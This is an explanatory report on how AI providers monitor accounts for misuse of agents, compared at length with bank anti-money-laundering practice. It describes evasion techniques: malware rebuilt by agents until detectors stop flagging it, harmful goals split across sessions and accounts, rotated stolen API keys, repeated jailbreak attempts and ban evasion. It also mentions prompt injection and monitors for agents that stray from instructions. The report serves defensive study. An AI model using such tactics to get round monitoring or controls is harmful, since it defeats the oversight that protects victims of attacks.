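# Account-level monitoring and enforcement against misuse of AI agents

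## Accounts, agents and the banking model

Account-level monitoring means judging a customer of an AI service by what the account does over many sessions. A session is one conversation or one run of an AI agent from start to finish. An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop and acts through tools, such as a browser, a command line or an email account. Companies that sell agents, including Anthropic and OpenAI, forbid some uses in their terms, look for those uses, and warn, restrict or ban the accounts responsible. Banks have watched accounts for signs of crime for decades because the law requires it, and their practice is the closest older model for this work.

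According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, a Russian espionage group that the company calls GTG-20006 used its model, Claude, in operations against more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. The group's agents checked whether security products had detected its malware and, if so, modified and rebuilt it until nothing flagged it. The new version then went onto disposable servers for use in live attacks. Other automated workflows registered web domains, sent phishing emails (messages that trick people into giving up access) and watched for victims who fell for them. The human operator stepped in mainly to adjust the instructions for these workflows. Anthropic disrupted the operation. It describes the cases in its report as notable and novel, far from typical misuse, but thinks an automated loop of testing and rebuilding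 malware could, at least in theory, get past new detections faster than defenders can write them.

### What changes when the model can act

A person who asks a chatbot for a phishing email still has to find the addresses, rent a server, send the message and read the replies, so their time and skill limit the harm they can do. An agent can do those jobs itself. ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI released in July 2025, already had a remote browser, a terminal for running code and access to outside data such as the user's Google Drive (OpenAI, *ChatGPT Agent System Card*, 2025). Newer products need less attention from their users. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes "dots", always-on agents that each have their own cloud computer and browser, handle recurring work, and often delegate to subagents, which are other agents that the main one starts and directs.

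Agents can keep working unattended. Anthropic traced another espionage operation, GTG-10007, to Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates, who targeted roughly fifty organisations. Thirteen of their agents ran on a schedule, downloading material from target websites, and the group's search for software flaws continued while the operators were away. Monitors are separate systems that read an agent's activity and flag suspected harm, and unattended work changes where they find evidence. A chatbot's log is mostly a person's words and the model's replies, whereas an agent's log may hold one short instruction followed by thousands of tool calls, the commands the model uses to open a page, run a program or send a file.

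The same operators ran what Anthropic calls agent swarms. A lead agent split reconnaissance into tasks and assigned them to many subagents in parallel. Saved files carried target lists, stolen credentials and standing instructions from one session to the next. Any single session therefore contained only part of the campaign. The link between sessions was the account, or handful of accounts, they ran under.

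### Three layers of defence

AI companies try to stop misuse through the model's own refusals, real-time filters on requests, and reviews of accounts over time. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists these as model refusals, system-level classifiers, and offline detection with threat disruption. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes much the same arrangement. The three layers differ mostly in how much of a customer's activity each one covers.

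Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and a model decides whether to refuse based on the current conversation. On OpenAI's own cyber jailbreak tests, which use prompts crafted to get round that training, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but a patient attacker still has good odds. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in twenty attempts would be about 83%. This is only an illustration, because real attempts are not independent and other safeguards could still stop an attack, but it shows why repetition is a problem for any defence that assesses each attempt separately.

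The real-time filter is a separate system that scans requests and responses as they pass. OpenAI's filter has two stages. A fast classifier checks whether the content touches on biology or cybersecurity. If it does, a slower model trained to reason about safety assigns the response to a category in a list of threats and blocks it if it ranks as high-risk. For some higher-risk uses, OpenAI also reads patterns in the model's internal activations and pauses the output while another check runs. Anthropic's classifiers can add instructions that steer the model's reply away from harm or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the reply.

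Account review considers an account's history. OpenAI calls this "actor level enforcement" and may send an account that reaches a risk threshold to deeper automated review and, in certain cases, to a human reviewer. The outcome can range from extra monitoring to a ban. Account review is the slowest layer, and OpenAI calls it a coarse tool.

Some misuse is visible only at the account level. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, points out that a request to click a button on a website could come from a customer testing an interface or running a click farm that defrauds advertisers. A better classifier for single requests would not help, because the two requests can be identical. The differences are in how many clicks there are, on what, and for how long.

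An attack split into small tasks poses the same difficulty. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 campaign against thirty targets. The attackers gave Anthropic's coding agent innocent-looking jobs, such as mapping a system or validating credentials. Anthropic identified the misuse by piecing together evidence from separate agent sessions.

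Repeated attempts are also evidence of misuse. The twenty jailbreak attempts in the calculation above stand out as a run of failures in the account's history, but a filter that reads one request at a time can't detect that pattern. OpenAI treats repeated attempts to chain exploits (working attacks on software flaws) as possible grounds for action, even though a security researcher may have good reason to write any one exploit. A sudden change in behavior can also matter, so Anthropic compares spikes in an account's activity with typical usage.

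The layers are less separate in practice, because an account's history affects how the two faster ones treat its next request. OpenAI makes the model refuse a wider range of requests from accounts it already rates as higher-risk, and it gives its monitoring systems more context for those accounts.

Reviewing one account at a time can also miss an attacker who opens many accounts and gives each a harmless-looking share of the job. In simulated traffic, Brown and colleagues caught such attacks about 30% earlier with a monitor that pooled evidence across accounts than with one that read a single transcript at a time. Stolen API keys are a different problem. A customer's software uses its key to identify itself to the provider, so a thief who has the key acts under the owner's name. One hacktivist in Anthropic's report ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys, rotating among them to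 blend in with the rightful owners' traffic.

### How a bank watches an account

US bank examiners use a manual by the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC), a body of the federal banking regulators. Its chapter on suspicious activity is titled *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, where BSA stands for the Bank Secrecy Act, the main American law on the subject. Under this chapter and the rules on knowing the customer, a bank's work has seven steps.

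1. Identify the customer. The bank must reach a reasonable belief that it knows the customer's true identity.
2. Form an expectation of normal activity. The bank has to understand what the relationship is for, FFIEC explains, and build a risk profile from that. The account's own history is a poor guide if it was odd from the start. FFIEC's example is a check-cashing business, which should be withdrawing cash to pay its customers, but which deposits large sums of it instead.
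3. Screen transactions. Software compares payments with rules, with the customer's profile or with the behaviour of similar customers.
4. Raise an alert. An alert is a request for further review, and the bank has not yet concluded anything about the customer.
5. Investigate. Staff look for a reasonable explanation in what the bank knows about the customer and the payment.
6. Report. If the suspicion survives, the bank files a confidential report with the authorities.
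7. Restrict or close the account, or keep it open and go on watching.

The FFIEC treats the steps from the alert onward as interdependent, since a breakdown in one can undermine the reporting that follows. For example, a good filter achieves little if staff don't have time to read its alerts.

Older screening systems checked activity against fixed thresholds and known patterns of crime, while newer ones learn from the data what unusual behaviour looks like. *Becoming Suspicious Across Borders* (2026) warns that the patterns that lead these newer systems to flag behaviour as suspicious may be only partly understood. The same concern applies to a classifier that reads an agent's tool calls.

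Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists the steps that the company's team for investigating serious misuse follows: detect, investigate, attribute, disrupt, strengthen and share. Most of these match the bank's list, but identification comes later. Anthropic's investigators work out who is behind the activity after they have found it, and only "where the evidence allows", whereas a bank establishes who the customer is before it opens the account. The team also feeds its findings back into the classifiers and the product, since Anthropic builds what was misused.

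### Structuring and decomposition

American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000, and some customers try to avoid the report by keeping their transactions smaller, which is called structuring. The regulation that FFIEC quotes covers cash transactions in any amount, at one or more institutions, on one or more days, if the purpose is to evade the report. *Structured transactions*, a federal rule in the eCFR, forbids structuring, so a person can break the law by splitting up cash even if it was legally obtained.

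A filter that flags only daily cash above $10,000 will miss ten deposits of $3,000 made over 15 days, even though they total $30,000. FFIEC therefore describes reports that add up smaller deposits over a period, or pick out those between $7,000 and $10,000. FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crimes bureau, has told banks that they must have systems to identify accounts that show signs of this kind of suspicious activity.

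The counterpart in AI misuse is decomposition, which means splitting a harmful goal into requests that each look harmless. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) explains that an attacker using agents can spread these requests over many messages and route them to different tools and outside agents, so that no tool or outside agent has the whole context. One of the benchmark's harder tests alternates the requests with innocent, unrelated ones. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites structuring as a precedent for penalising attempts to evade monitoring. OpenAI has a contractual version of such a penalty in its usage terms, which prohibit users from bypassing protective measures.

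The comparison with split deposits is a good one until the pieces have to be added up. A bank can total a customer's deposits without knowing what the customer intended, but a monitor has to work out what a port scan, a login script and a file-compression job might amount to together. There may be several answers, most of them lawful. Requests also have no equivalent of the $10,000 reporting threshold that split deposits are meant to stay under.

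Splitting is also much weaker evidence of wrongdoing in an agent's log than in a bank's. A run of cash deposits just under the limit looks odd in itself, but agents ordinarily divide a job into parts, as OpenAI's dots routinely do. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* notes that an agent typically commits smaller harms, such as gaining access to credentials, several requests before the one that completes the plan. A provider that waits until the whole plan is clear will therefore often act too late.

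### Where the comparison holds and where it fails

AI providers resemble banks most in the problem they face. Both have continuing relationships with their account holders, so both can check whether today's activity fits what they know of the customer. Both are looking for rare offenders among many ordinary users, and the offenders adapt to whatever the company does. Neither can catch them all. FFIEC says that a bank cannot detect and report every illicit transaction, and it tells examiners to concentrate on whether the bank's procedures are sound. That seems the right standard for AI providers too, because a single missed case proves little about the quality of the system.

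Banks and AI providers also share a weakness, which is that they can identify an account but can't be sure who is using it. Agents are now making this worse for banks. American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* reports that Chris Ward, head of enterprise payments at the American bank Truist, had built working agents in about ten minutes and doubted that the bank's systems would distinguish their activity from Ward's. The company that runs an agent has a better chance of distinguishing it from its owner, but can't tell from the API key alone whether the person using the key is its owner or a thief.

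The most obvious difference is legal duty. The law requires banks to monitor and report, and examiners inspect how they do it. AI providers act mostly under contract, enforcing a usage policy that the customer has accepted. In 2025 *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* called misuse monitoring in AI a nascent field and contrasted it with money-laundering controls that are written into law. An AI provider therefore largely chooses which conduct to forbid, how hard to look for it and what to do on finding it. It can change its approach faster than a bank can, but its customers, and the people those customers might harm, have less assurance that anyone is looking for misuse.

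Banks and AI providers also see very different kinds of data. A bank's records list an amount, a date and the accounts at either end, so they are easy to filter but show little about purpose. An AI provider has free text and tool calls, and may have the plan itself in the customer's own words. This must sometimes make intent much easier to judge, but Anthropic's biology cases suggest that it doesn't always. The company found five instances of people using its models in ways that could support biological weapons development. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) reports that all were working scientists and that Anthropic did not assert that they meant harm. In one case, a user asked for help with a grant application for risky virus research at a military institute, and the company did not know whether anyone intended to turn the work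 into a weapon. More text gives an investigator more evidence, but it intrudes further on the customer's privacy and can still leave intent unclear.

Speed matters more in monitoring agents than the banking model would suggest. FFIEC describes daily, monthly and rolling 30-day reports, among others, which suit an offence that consists of a pattern of deposits. In one intrusion that Anthropic investigated, the attackers went from a single stolen token to full administrative control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours, so a monthly review would have found the intrusion only afterwards.

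AI providers have a large advantage over banks because they own the system that performs the act. A bank can refuse a payment, but the fraud or drug sale behind the money usually happened elsewhere. When an agent breaks into a network, the model choosing each command runs on computers the provider controls, so the provider can cut it off partway through. OpenAI's monitor for agents that stray from their users' instructions can already pause or end a conversation in progress, and a similar mechanism could be used against users who mean harm. The monitor runs alongside the agent, however, so damage can occur before it intervenes. Some requests also reach OpenAI with nothing to link them into one conversation, and for these the system can raise an alert but cannot automatically pause the work.

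Banning an account also doesn't disable anything the customer has already built and taken away. A consultant in Mali used Claude to do the engineering for Lakana 360, a surveillance platform that monitored about 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic banned the account, but The Next Web reports that the platform was by then running on other models on local machines, so the ban had no effect on it.

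## Establishing who is behind an account

When an AI provider bans an account, the person or organisation behind it can open a new one. To make a ban last, the provider has to connect the account's activity to whoever is responsible for it. Banks make this connection through know-your-customer (KYC) checks. US federal regulations, published online in the eCFR, require a bank to obtain a name, an address, an identification number and, for an individual, a date of birth before it opens an account. AI providers usually collect much less at sign-up and ask for more later.

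### From an email address to a vetted organisation

An email address or phone number is the weakest evidence of identity in common use. It gives the provider a way to reach the customer, but one person can have many email addresses. Anthropic traced a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the genus that includes the smallpox virus, to an account that someone had created with a randomly generated email address shortly before using it.

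A payment card is better evidence, because a bank has normally identified the cardholder. OpenAI's *Safety best practices*, a guide for businesses that build products on its models, recommends making users register and log in. It adds that requiring a credit card or ID card reduces risk further. But a stolen card identifies the wrong person, and Anthropic has found stolen cards on fraudulent accounts.

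Government ID is harder to produce in quantity. Anthropic began asking some users for it in April 2026. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, the request can appear when a user tries to reach certain capabilities, during routine checks, or for other safety and compliance reasons. The user needs a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card, and may have to take a live selfie. Persona, an outside company, collects and holds the images. Anthropic can view them on Persona's platform, for example to review an appeal, but does not keep copies.

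Organisations must also give their legal name, address and registration number. According to OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, the company may ask for official documents, a description of the intended use, and evidence that the applicant is entitled to act for the organisation. It may also check the answers against business or tax records.

OpenAI introduced an early version of this check, Verified Organization, in April 2025. Organisations that passed it could use advanced models through the API, which lets customers' software call the models. Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025) reports that verification required a government ID from a supported country, and that each ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days. An analyst quoted in IT Brew's *OpenAI's API verification for orgs a first step, say analysts* (2025) pointed out that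 the scheme verified organisations, not their individual users. One employee's ID could therefore be enough for everyone with access to the organisation's API key.

OpenAI's current rule is stricter. A person can verify only one account or organisation, and may lose access by trying to verify more. Anyone who wants to run many verified accounts therefore needs a different person's identity document, such as a passport, for each one. The rule probably also inconveniences honest users, such as a consultant who runs two companies.

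### Checks that rise with the risk

Providers increasingly reserve their strictest checks for customers who want their most dangerous capabilities. Cybersecurity is the clearest case. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a request to find vulnerabilities in code, which could come from someone about to patch the code or attack it. Knowing more about the requester might help distinguish the two, so in February 2026 OpenAI began a pilot in which customers who passed identity checks met fewer refusals and blocks.

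In April the company extended the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argues that clear criteria, including strong KYC, are fairer than having the company decide case by case who deserves to defend themselves. The programme is now called Daybreak and has two tiers:

- Daybreak Blue is open to individuals and organisations doing defensive work, such as analysing malware or checking patches. OpenAI requires individuals to be at least 18, have a paid plan, verify their identity and log in with a physical security key.
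- Daybreak Red is for authorised attacks, such as testing a client's network by breaking into it. Only businesses and other organisations can apply, and they need a separate approval. Its most capable model, GPT-6 Cyber, needs another approval on top of that.

Customers in the Red tier can get far more help with attack techniques than other customers. OpenAI tested its models on requests for advanced techniques, such as chaining exploits or bypassing a login. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of these requests with ordinary access and 2.0% with Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, the specialised model in the Red tier, completed 95.0%. Blue removes the real-time filters that block some defensive work, but the model itself still refuses nearly all of these requests. Vetting organisations therefore matters most, because an individual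 who passes an ID check gains little help with the most dangerous tasks.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* shows what such vetting can involve. Individuals can join only the lowest of its three tiers, Defense Access. A firm that wants Red Team Access must attest to security controls such as background checks and company-controlled devices. It must also prove that it does red teaming, for example with an accreditation or a recent credit for finding a catalogued software flaw. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, and warns that a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough. Anthropic and the US government together review each applicant for the highest tier, which covers attacks on systems such as power grids.

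Banks also investigate some customers more closely than others, but their scrutiny depends heavily on who the customer is, while an AI provider's depends more on which model the customer wants. For example, FinCEN's *Guidance on Obtaining and Retaining Beneficial Ownership Information* (2010) names certain trusts and shell companies as customers who may pose a heightened risk. (A beneficial owner is the person who ultimately owns or controls an account, whatever name is on it.)

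Applicants to the cyber programmes describe their work in advance, so an AI provider could compare an account's stated purpose with its actual use, as banks do. If a firm that joined to review its own code began scanning strangers' networks, the mismatch would be informative even if each scan looked routine.

A provider can also ask for more proof of identity when it becomes suspicious. When Anthropic detects signs that someone is reselling access or using Claude from a country the company doesn't serve, its systems can require the user to verify their identity, and the company bans accounts that fail. This spares most customers the check, but the provider may learn who someone is only after the harm has begun.

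Identification doesn't replace monitoring in banking or AI. FinCEN's *Interagency Interpretive Guidance on Customer Identification* warns banks that identifying customers will not by itself satisfy their other duties, such as reporting suspicious activity. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* likewise says the company doesn't expect these measures to prevent all misuse. A verified customer can still become dishonest or lose control of the account, and the physical key addresses only the loss of control. The ID check links a real person to the account, and the key then protects later logins from anyone who has stolen the password, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* (2026).

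### The customer's customers

Many people who use a model have no account with its provider. They use a tutoring app, a coding tool or a customer-service agent, and the business that made it sends their requests to the provider under its own account. If one of the business's 10,000 users asks for help with a weapon, the provider may see only that the request came from the business's account.

OpenAI's remedy is the safety identifier, a stable code that lets it identify which requests come from the same end user. OpenAI's guidance for developers describes how it works.

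1. The business gives each user a code. OpenAI recommends hashing the user's email address or internal ID, which means running it through a function that always turns the same input into the same string of characters but is hard to reverse. A visitor who hasn't logged in can have a code for the session instead.
2. The business's software sends the code with each request. The code doesn't carry over automatically from one of OpenAI's interfaces to another, so the software has to supply it each time.
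3. OpenAI's classifiers assess the requests, and the code shows which of them belong together.
4. If a user seems to be breaking the rules, OpenAI may hold back the reply while it runs further checks.
5. If OpenAI is highly confident of a violation, it can block that code and leave the business's other users alone.
6. The business has to stop the blocked person from opening a new account with it.

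The scheme's weakest point is the link between the code and the person, because OpenAI sees only the code. If someone blocked under one email address can sign up again with another, the business's software will produce a new code, which will look to OpenAI like a new user with a clean history. A business that offers its product without a login has even less control, because a session code may last only one visit. OpenAI can't fix either problem itself, because it has deliberately avoided learning who the user is.

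Safety identifiers are also optional. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* says that if an organisation doesn't send them, OpenAI may respond to suspicious activity by temporarily suspending the whole organisation's access, but if it does, OpenAI may suspend only the user concerned. This gives honest businesses a reason to send identifiers, but a business that is itself behind the misuse could send any codes it liked.

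Some requests pass through yet another company, such as Vercel, whose gateway lets developers reach several providers' models. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* explains that the gateway forwards the developer's code to whichever company serves the request, in the field that OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta uses for it. The code reaches the provider only if every company in between passes it on correctly.

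Banks have a similar problem in correspondent banking, where one bank holds an account for another and handles payments for clients it has never met. FFIEC includes in this category payable-through accounts, which let a foreign bank's clients draw on an American account directly. American rules deal with the problem mainly by making the bank investigate the intermediary. According to *Due Diligence Measures for Certain Types of Accounts Involving Foreign Persons*, published by the CFTC, the American futures regulator, financial institutions need a programme designed to continually detect and report money laundering through any correspondent account. FinCEN's *Anti Money Laundering Programs* describes additional standards for certain foreign banks, including some with offshore licences.

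The duty doesn't usually extend to everyone behind the intermediary. When a foreign institution holds a pooled account with a securities or futures firm, the firm must investigate that institution. But FinCEN's *Application of the Regulations Requiring Special Due Diligence Programs* (2006) says the firm generally need not investigate other foreign institutions whose money may be in the account.

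An AI provider could follow the same principle by judging a business on how well it controls its own users. OpenAI does this to some extent, since an organisation can lose its access if its users commit repeated violations. The cyber programmes are much stricter. OpenAI bars customers from passing Daybreak access on to outside users. Anthropic approves each outside service separately, and currently approves none that lets the business's customers prompt the model themselves.

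Unlike a correspondent bank, an AI provider can often read what the end user asked for. When the customer's contract forbids storing that text, the provider doesn't know who the user is and can see little of what they do. OpenAI gives this as a reason to limit access to its more permissive cyber models in such cases, particularly when customers use them through other companies' platforms.

### Linking accounts to each other

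A provider that doesn't know who owns an account may still be able to tell that two accounts have the same owner. The accounts might share a payment card, a device or a network address, or send similar requests at similar hours. Anthropic uses metadata (information about requests other than their content) and irregular activity to find accounts that belong to proxy services, which pass on requests from customers who want to hide their location. It tries to identify the organisation behind the whole group before acting, because banning the accounts one at a time achieves less.

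The orthopoxvirus account's random email address proved little, but its operator logged in through proxies that had also been used by an account farm Anthropic had already banned. The account turned out to belong to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, who together exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. The link to the farm correctly identified the reseller, but it would have been wrong to treat it as evidence about the person who wrote the grant application, who was only one of those customers.

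Innocent people also share network addresses, payment cards and devices. An office may send all its staff's traffic through one address and pay for their accounts with one card. A family may share a laptop. A VPN, which routes its users' traffic through its own servers, can put thousands of strangers behind a single address, and many of them only want privacy.

A made-up example shows how much the strength of a link matters. Suppose 1,000 accounts use one VPN address, and one of them is a new account belonging to someone the provider has banned. If the provider bans every account at the address, it will ban 999 innocent accounts along with the right one. Now suppose the new account's device settings also match the old account's, and 1 in 200 other users would match by chance. This leaves about five innocent accounts and the guilty one. If the provider also checks for a pattern of requests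 that only 1 in 50 users would share by chance, the expected number of innocent matches falls to about 0.1, and a matching account is the right one about 91% of the time.

The calculation works only if the clues are independent, and in a household or an office they aren't. A teenager and a parent who share a laptop, an internet connection and a payment card match on all three, but this proves little more than that they live in the same home. In an office, company-issued laptops may also be identical. How each person uses their account is then the best remaining way to tell them apart. A provider should therefore be slow to extend a ban from one account to others based on technical links alone.

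### Returning after a ban

Ban evasion means returning to a service after a ban through another account or someone else's access. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says that when the company bans a user, it may also ban their other accounts and try to detect and stop new ones. This doesn't always succeed. The person behind the 2026 mass shooting at Tumbler Ridge in Canada had a second ChatGPT account after OpenAI banned the first.

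Organised groups can return quickly after a ban. In May 2026 Anthropic banned the accounts behind a platform that gave dozens of life-science researchers covert access to Claude from regions where the company doesn't offer it. It also worked with partners to take down the relay networks that carried the traffic. The operator was back within days. Within weeks the platform's developers were working from consumer subscriptions registered under new identities, and its users were still reaching Claude through other companies that had contracts barring data storage.

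Resellers and stolen API keys make even a correct identity misleading. A reseller's account may have a verified owner who is not the person using it. If a key was stolen, banning the account holder would punish the victim of the theft.

### Networks of fraudulent accounts

The largest networks that Anthropic describes exist to copy its models through distillation, a standard way of training a model on the answers of a more capable one. Anthropic calls distillation illicit when someone does it covertly, without permission and on an industrial scale. In its September 2026 report, the company says it has disrupted campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories since February and gives the number of exchanges for five of them.

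| Laboratory | Exchanges attributed to it | Period in 2026 | Accounts reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | Nearly 5,000 in one of two main pools |
| Moonshot AI | Over 23 million | May to July | 5,380 |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | No count given |
| Zhipu | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 273 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | Over 1,500 |

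The account counts don't always cover the same period as the exchanges. Zhipu's 273 accounts, for instance, belong to a ten-day run.

Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account, which is heavy use. Xiaomi's campaign averaged only about 13 a day per account. A single developer could easily send that many, so if the accounts shared the work evenly, a daily limit on each account would not have caught Xiaomi's campaign.

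Alibaba's campaign also shows that a partial ban achieves little. One of its two pools of accounts used disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and residential proxies, which make traffic appear to come from people's homes. When Anthropic banned that pool, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the other. Some accounts in the second pool had also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Anthropic says it attributes the campaigns to particular laboratories with high confidence, but because of this overlap, a shared network can't by itself show which laboratory sent a request.

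Other laboratories were less visible because they worked through intermediaries. SenseTime bought records of other people's exchanges with Claude from data vendors. MiniMax set up a proxy service through a shell company that didn't disclose its parent. A check of the shell company's registration papers might have found nothing wrong. This is why banks ask who ultimately owns a company as well as whether it exists.

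Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded their customers' questions to Claude without telling them, and returned its answers as if their own models had written them. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 such requests in one ten-day period, including one from an engineer that contained live passwords and internal code from major Chinese companies. At least three parties could be considered to be behind an account that carries this traffic: the proxy service that opened it, the laboratory that used it, and the person who asked the question. Only the proxy service and the laboratory broke Anthropic's rules in routing the request to Claude.

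### What identity checks cost

Stricter identification would make such networks more expensive to run. If every one of Alibaba's 3,500 accounts had needed a different passport and a live face that matched it, the campaign would have been much harder to organise, though people who already use stolen cards and false identities would no doubt still have tried. Stricter checks also require honest customers to prove who they are, which some of them can't do.

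Some applicants can't provide acceptable documents. Both Anthropic and OpenAI reject digital IDs and temporary paper IDs, and OpenAI accepts identity documents only from supported countries. Daybreak isn't available in every region. Anthropic admits small testing firms without an established credential to Red Team Access only if they have a business registration at least a year old and two certified testers. This would exclude a capable researcher who has just started a company.

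Others fail for reasons they never learn. OpenAI says that its staff cannot override a verification result or give more details about it. In *ID Verified, Then Locked Out by OpenAI*, a post on the company's community forum, a customer complains that a third-party service accepted their ID but OpenAI still refused access, without an explanation or a second attempt. A single complaint can't show how common this is, but it is consistent with the stated policy. OpenAI also admits that a technical fault in its own verification process led it to remove Daybreak Blue access from some individuals, who then had to reapply under the current rules with no guarantee of approval. People who fail these checks at OpenAI still keep their ordinary access.

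Stored identity documents are also a target for thieves, and a leaked image of someone's face can't be replaced in a few days like a stolen card. TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities* reports that some users worried about their data. Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID* describes online discussions of Persona that cited an earlier exposure of ID images in another context. Because Anthropic leaves the images with Persona, a break-in at Anthropic alone might not expose them. But OpenAI also uses Persona for its cyber programme, and Discord and Roblox use it for age checks, so a serious breach at Persona could affect customers of several services at once.

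The loss of anonymity is harder to measure. Gadget Review notes that people have generally been able to use chatbots under a pseudonym. If an account carries their passport details, people may not ask about an illness, an abusive partner or a crime they have witnessed, even if nobody ever reads the conversation. A chatbot user may be giving up privacy about nearly any subject, not just some privacy about money as a bank customer does.

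These drawbacks are a strong argument against demanding ID from everyone. An ID check is easier to justify for a customer who wants a model that will write working exploits, or for an account that already shows signs of resale. Even then, it may not give the provider the information it needs. In Anthropic's biology cases, with a verified name, the company would have known whom to ask about the purpose of the research, but the name would not have helped it judge whether the answer was true.

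## What the provider may see and keep

To judge an account on weeks of activity, a provider needs a record of those weeks, so it must decide what to log, how long to keep the log and which staff may read it. American law settles much of this for banks, which must keep Bank Secrecy Act records for five years. AI providers mostly set their own retention periods. Anthropic changed its rules for business customers twice in 2026, first to keep more and then to let some customers hold the records themselves.

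### What an agent exposes

An agent's log contains the user's instructions, the model's tool calls and whatever the agent came across while it worked. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, a help page for a product the company has since withdrawn, the agent could reach emails, files and account settings once a user had signed it in to a website or connected an app. It navigated web pages by taking screenshots of its browser window, which OpenAI stored with the conversation.

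Much of this material concerns people who never agreed to the provider's terms. If a user asks an agent to sort an inbox, the log may include a friend's medical news or a colleague's complaint about a manager.

OpenAI's agent paused at a login page so that the user could take over the browser and enter the password, and OpenAI captured no screenshots until the user handed the browser back. Credentials can still reach a log through ordinary work. The engineer's request that Moonshot relayed to Claude contained live passwords.

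Newer products take in more data. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes always-on agents that work across whichever apps the user connects. Computer History, an optional feature of ChatGPT on Macs, logs and summarises what the user does across applications and websites. An entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, *OpenAI's ChatGPT Computer History Feature Raises Privacy and Security Concerns* (2026), mentions the risks of data breaches and prompt injection, in which text planted on a page hijacks the model.

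Leaving the most intrusive material, such as screenshots, out of the log would make misuse harder to find. A record that an agent clicked a point on a screen shows very little without the screenshot, which may be the only evidence that the button belonged to someone else's server.

### How long providers keep it, and who reads it

The retention periods below come from the companies' own policies: OpenAI's guide to data in its API, OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, and Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"*. This section includes Google Cloud because it hosts other companies' models as well as Google's own.

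| Service | What the company keeps | Usual period | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | Prompts, responses and classifier results, in logs for monitoring abuse | Up to 30 days | Longer if the law requires it, or to protect the service or other people from harm |
| ChatGPT | Saved chats | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Longer for security or legal reasons |
| ChatGPT agent (withdrawn) | Chats, browsing history and screenshots | Until the user deleted them, then up to 90 days | None stated |
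| Anthropic's strongest models | Prompts and outputs | 30 days | Longer if safety systems flag them or the law requires it |
| Google Cloud, most Google models | Prompts logged after a classifier detects suspicious activity | Up to 90 days | Customers with a negotiated master agreement are exempt by default |
| Google Cloud, Claude Mythos and Fable and newer GPT models | All prompts and responses | Up to 30 days | Projects that the model's developer has approved for ZDR |

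Google Cloud therefore logs everything with the strongest models from Anthropic and OpenAI, but keeps it for less time than the little it saves with most of its own models. Logging everything helps much more against an attacker who splits up the work, because the company saves every request, whether or not a classifier finds it suspicious. But a 30-day limit helps a patient attacker, because by day 31 the provider has deleted its records of the plan's first steps, unless something has already flagged them.

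OpenAI has kept agent data for longer than chats since it launched Operator, its first browsing agent. *OpenAI's Operator May Store Deleted Data for Up to 90 Days* reports that the company said it needed the extra 60 days to combat misuse. *ChatGPT Data Privacy*, a guide by the consultancy DataNorth, gives the same 90-day period for ChatGPT's current cloud browser.

The companies limit who may read the logs. By default, Anthropic employees cannot read conversations the company keeps under the policy for its strongest models. A small group of approved reviewers can open them in certain cases, such as when an automated system flags possible harm, and a log that the reviewers cannot alter records each access. OpenAI allowed a limited number of authorised staff and outside contractors to read ChatGPT agent content, including screenshots, to investigate abuse, give support or handle legal matters.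 They could also use the content to improve OpenAI's models unless the user had opted out.

Google Cloud staff may read flagged prompts from customers on the standard online terms, but customers with a negotiated master agreement are exempt by default when they use Google's own models. Companies big enough to negotiate thus get more privacy than small developers, although nothing suggests that small developers are more dangerous.

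### What zero data retention removes

Under zero data retention (ZDR), the provider agrees not to store a customer's prompts and outputs. Hospitals, banks and law firms want this because they owe confidentiality to their own clients. OpenAI requires customers to get approval for ZDR and makes them responsible for ensuring that their users follow the rules. ZDR does not cover some services, including OpenAI's own endpoint for running agents, which stores the state of the work until the customer deletes it.

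Under zero data retention (ZDR), the provider doesn't keep the text that account-level review depends on. Suppose an attacker asks for a network map on Monday, a login script on Wednesday and a tool for compressing files on Friday. A filter that checks each request on arrival may pass all three, and by Friday the provider no longer has Monday's text to compare with the later requests. It also can't run an improved classifier on old traffic. If a victim reports a break-in, the provider can't look up what the account did.

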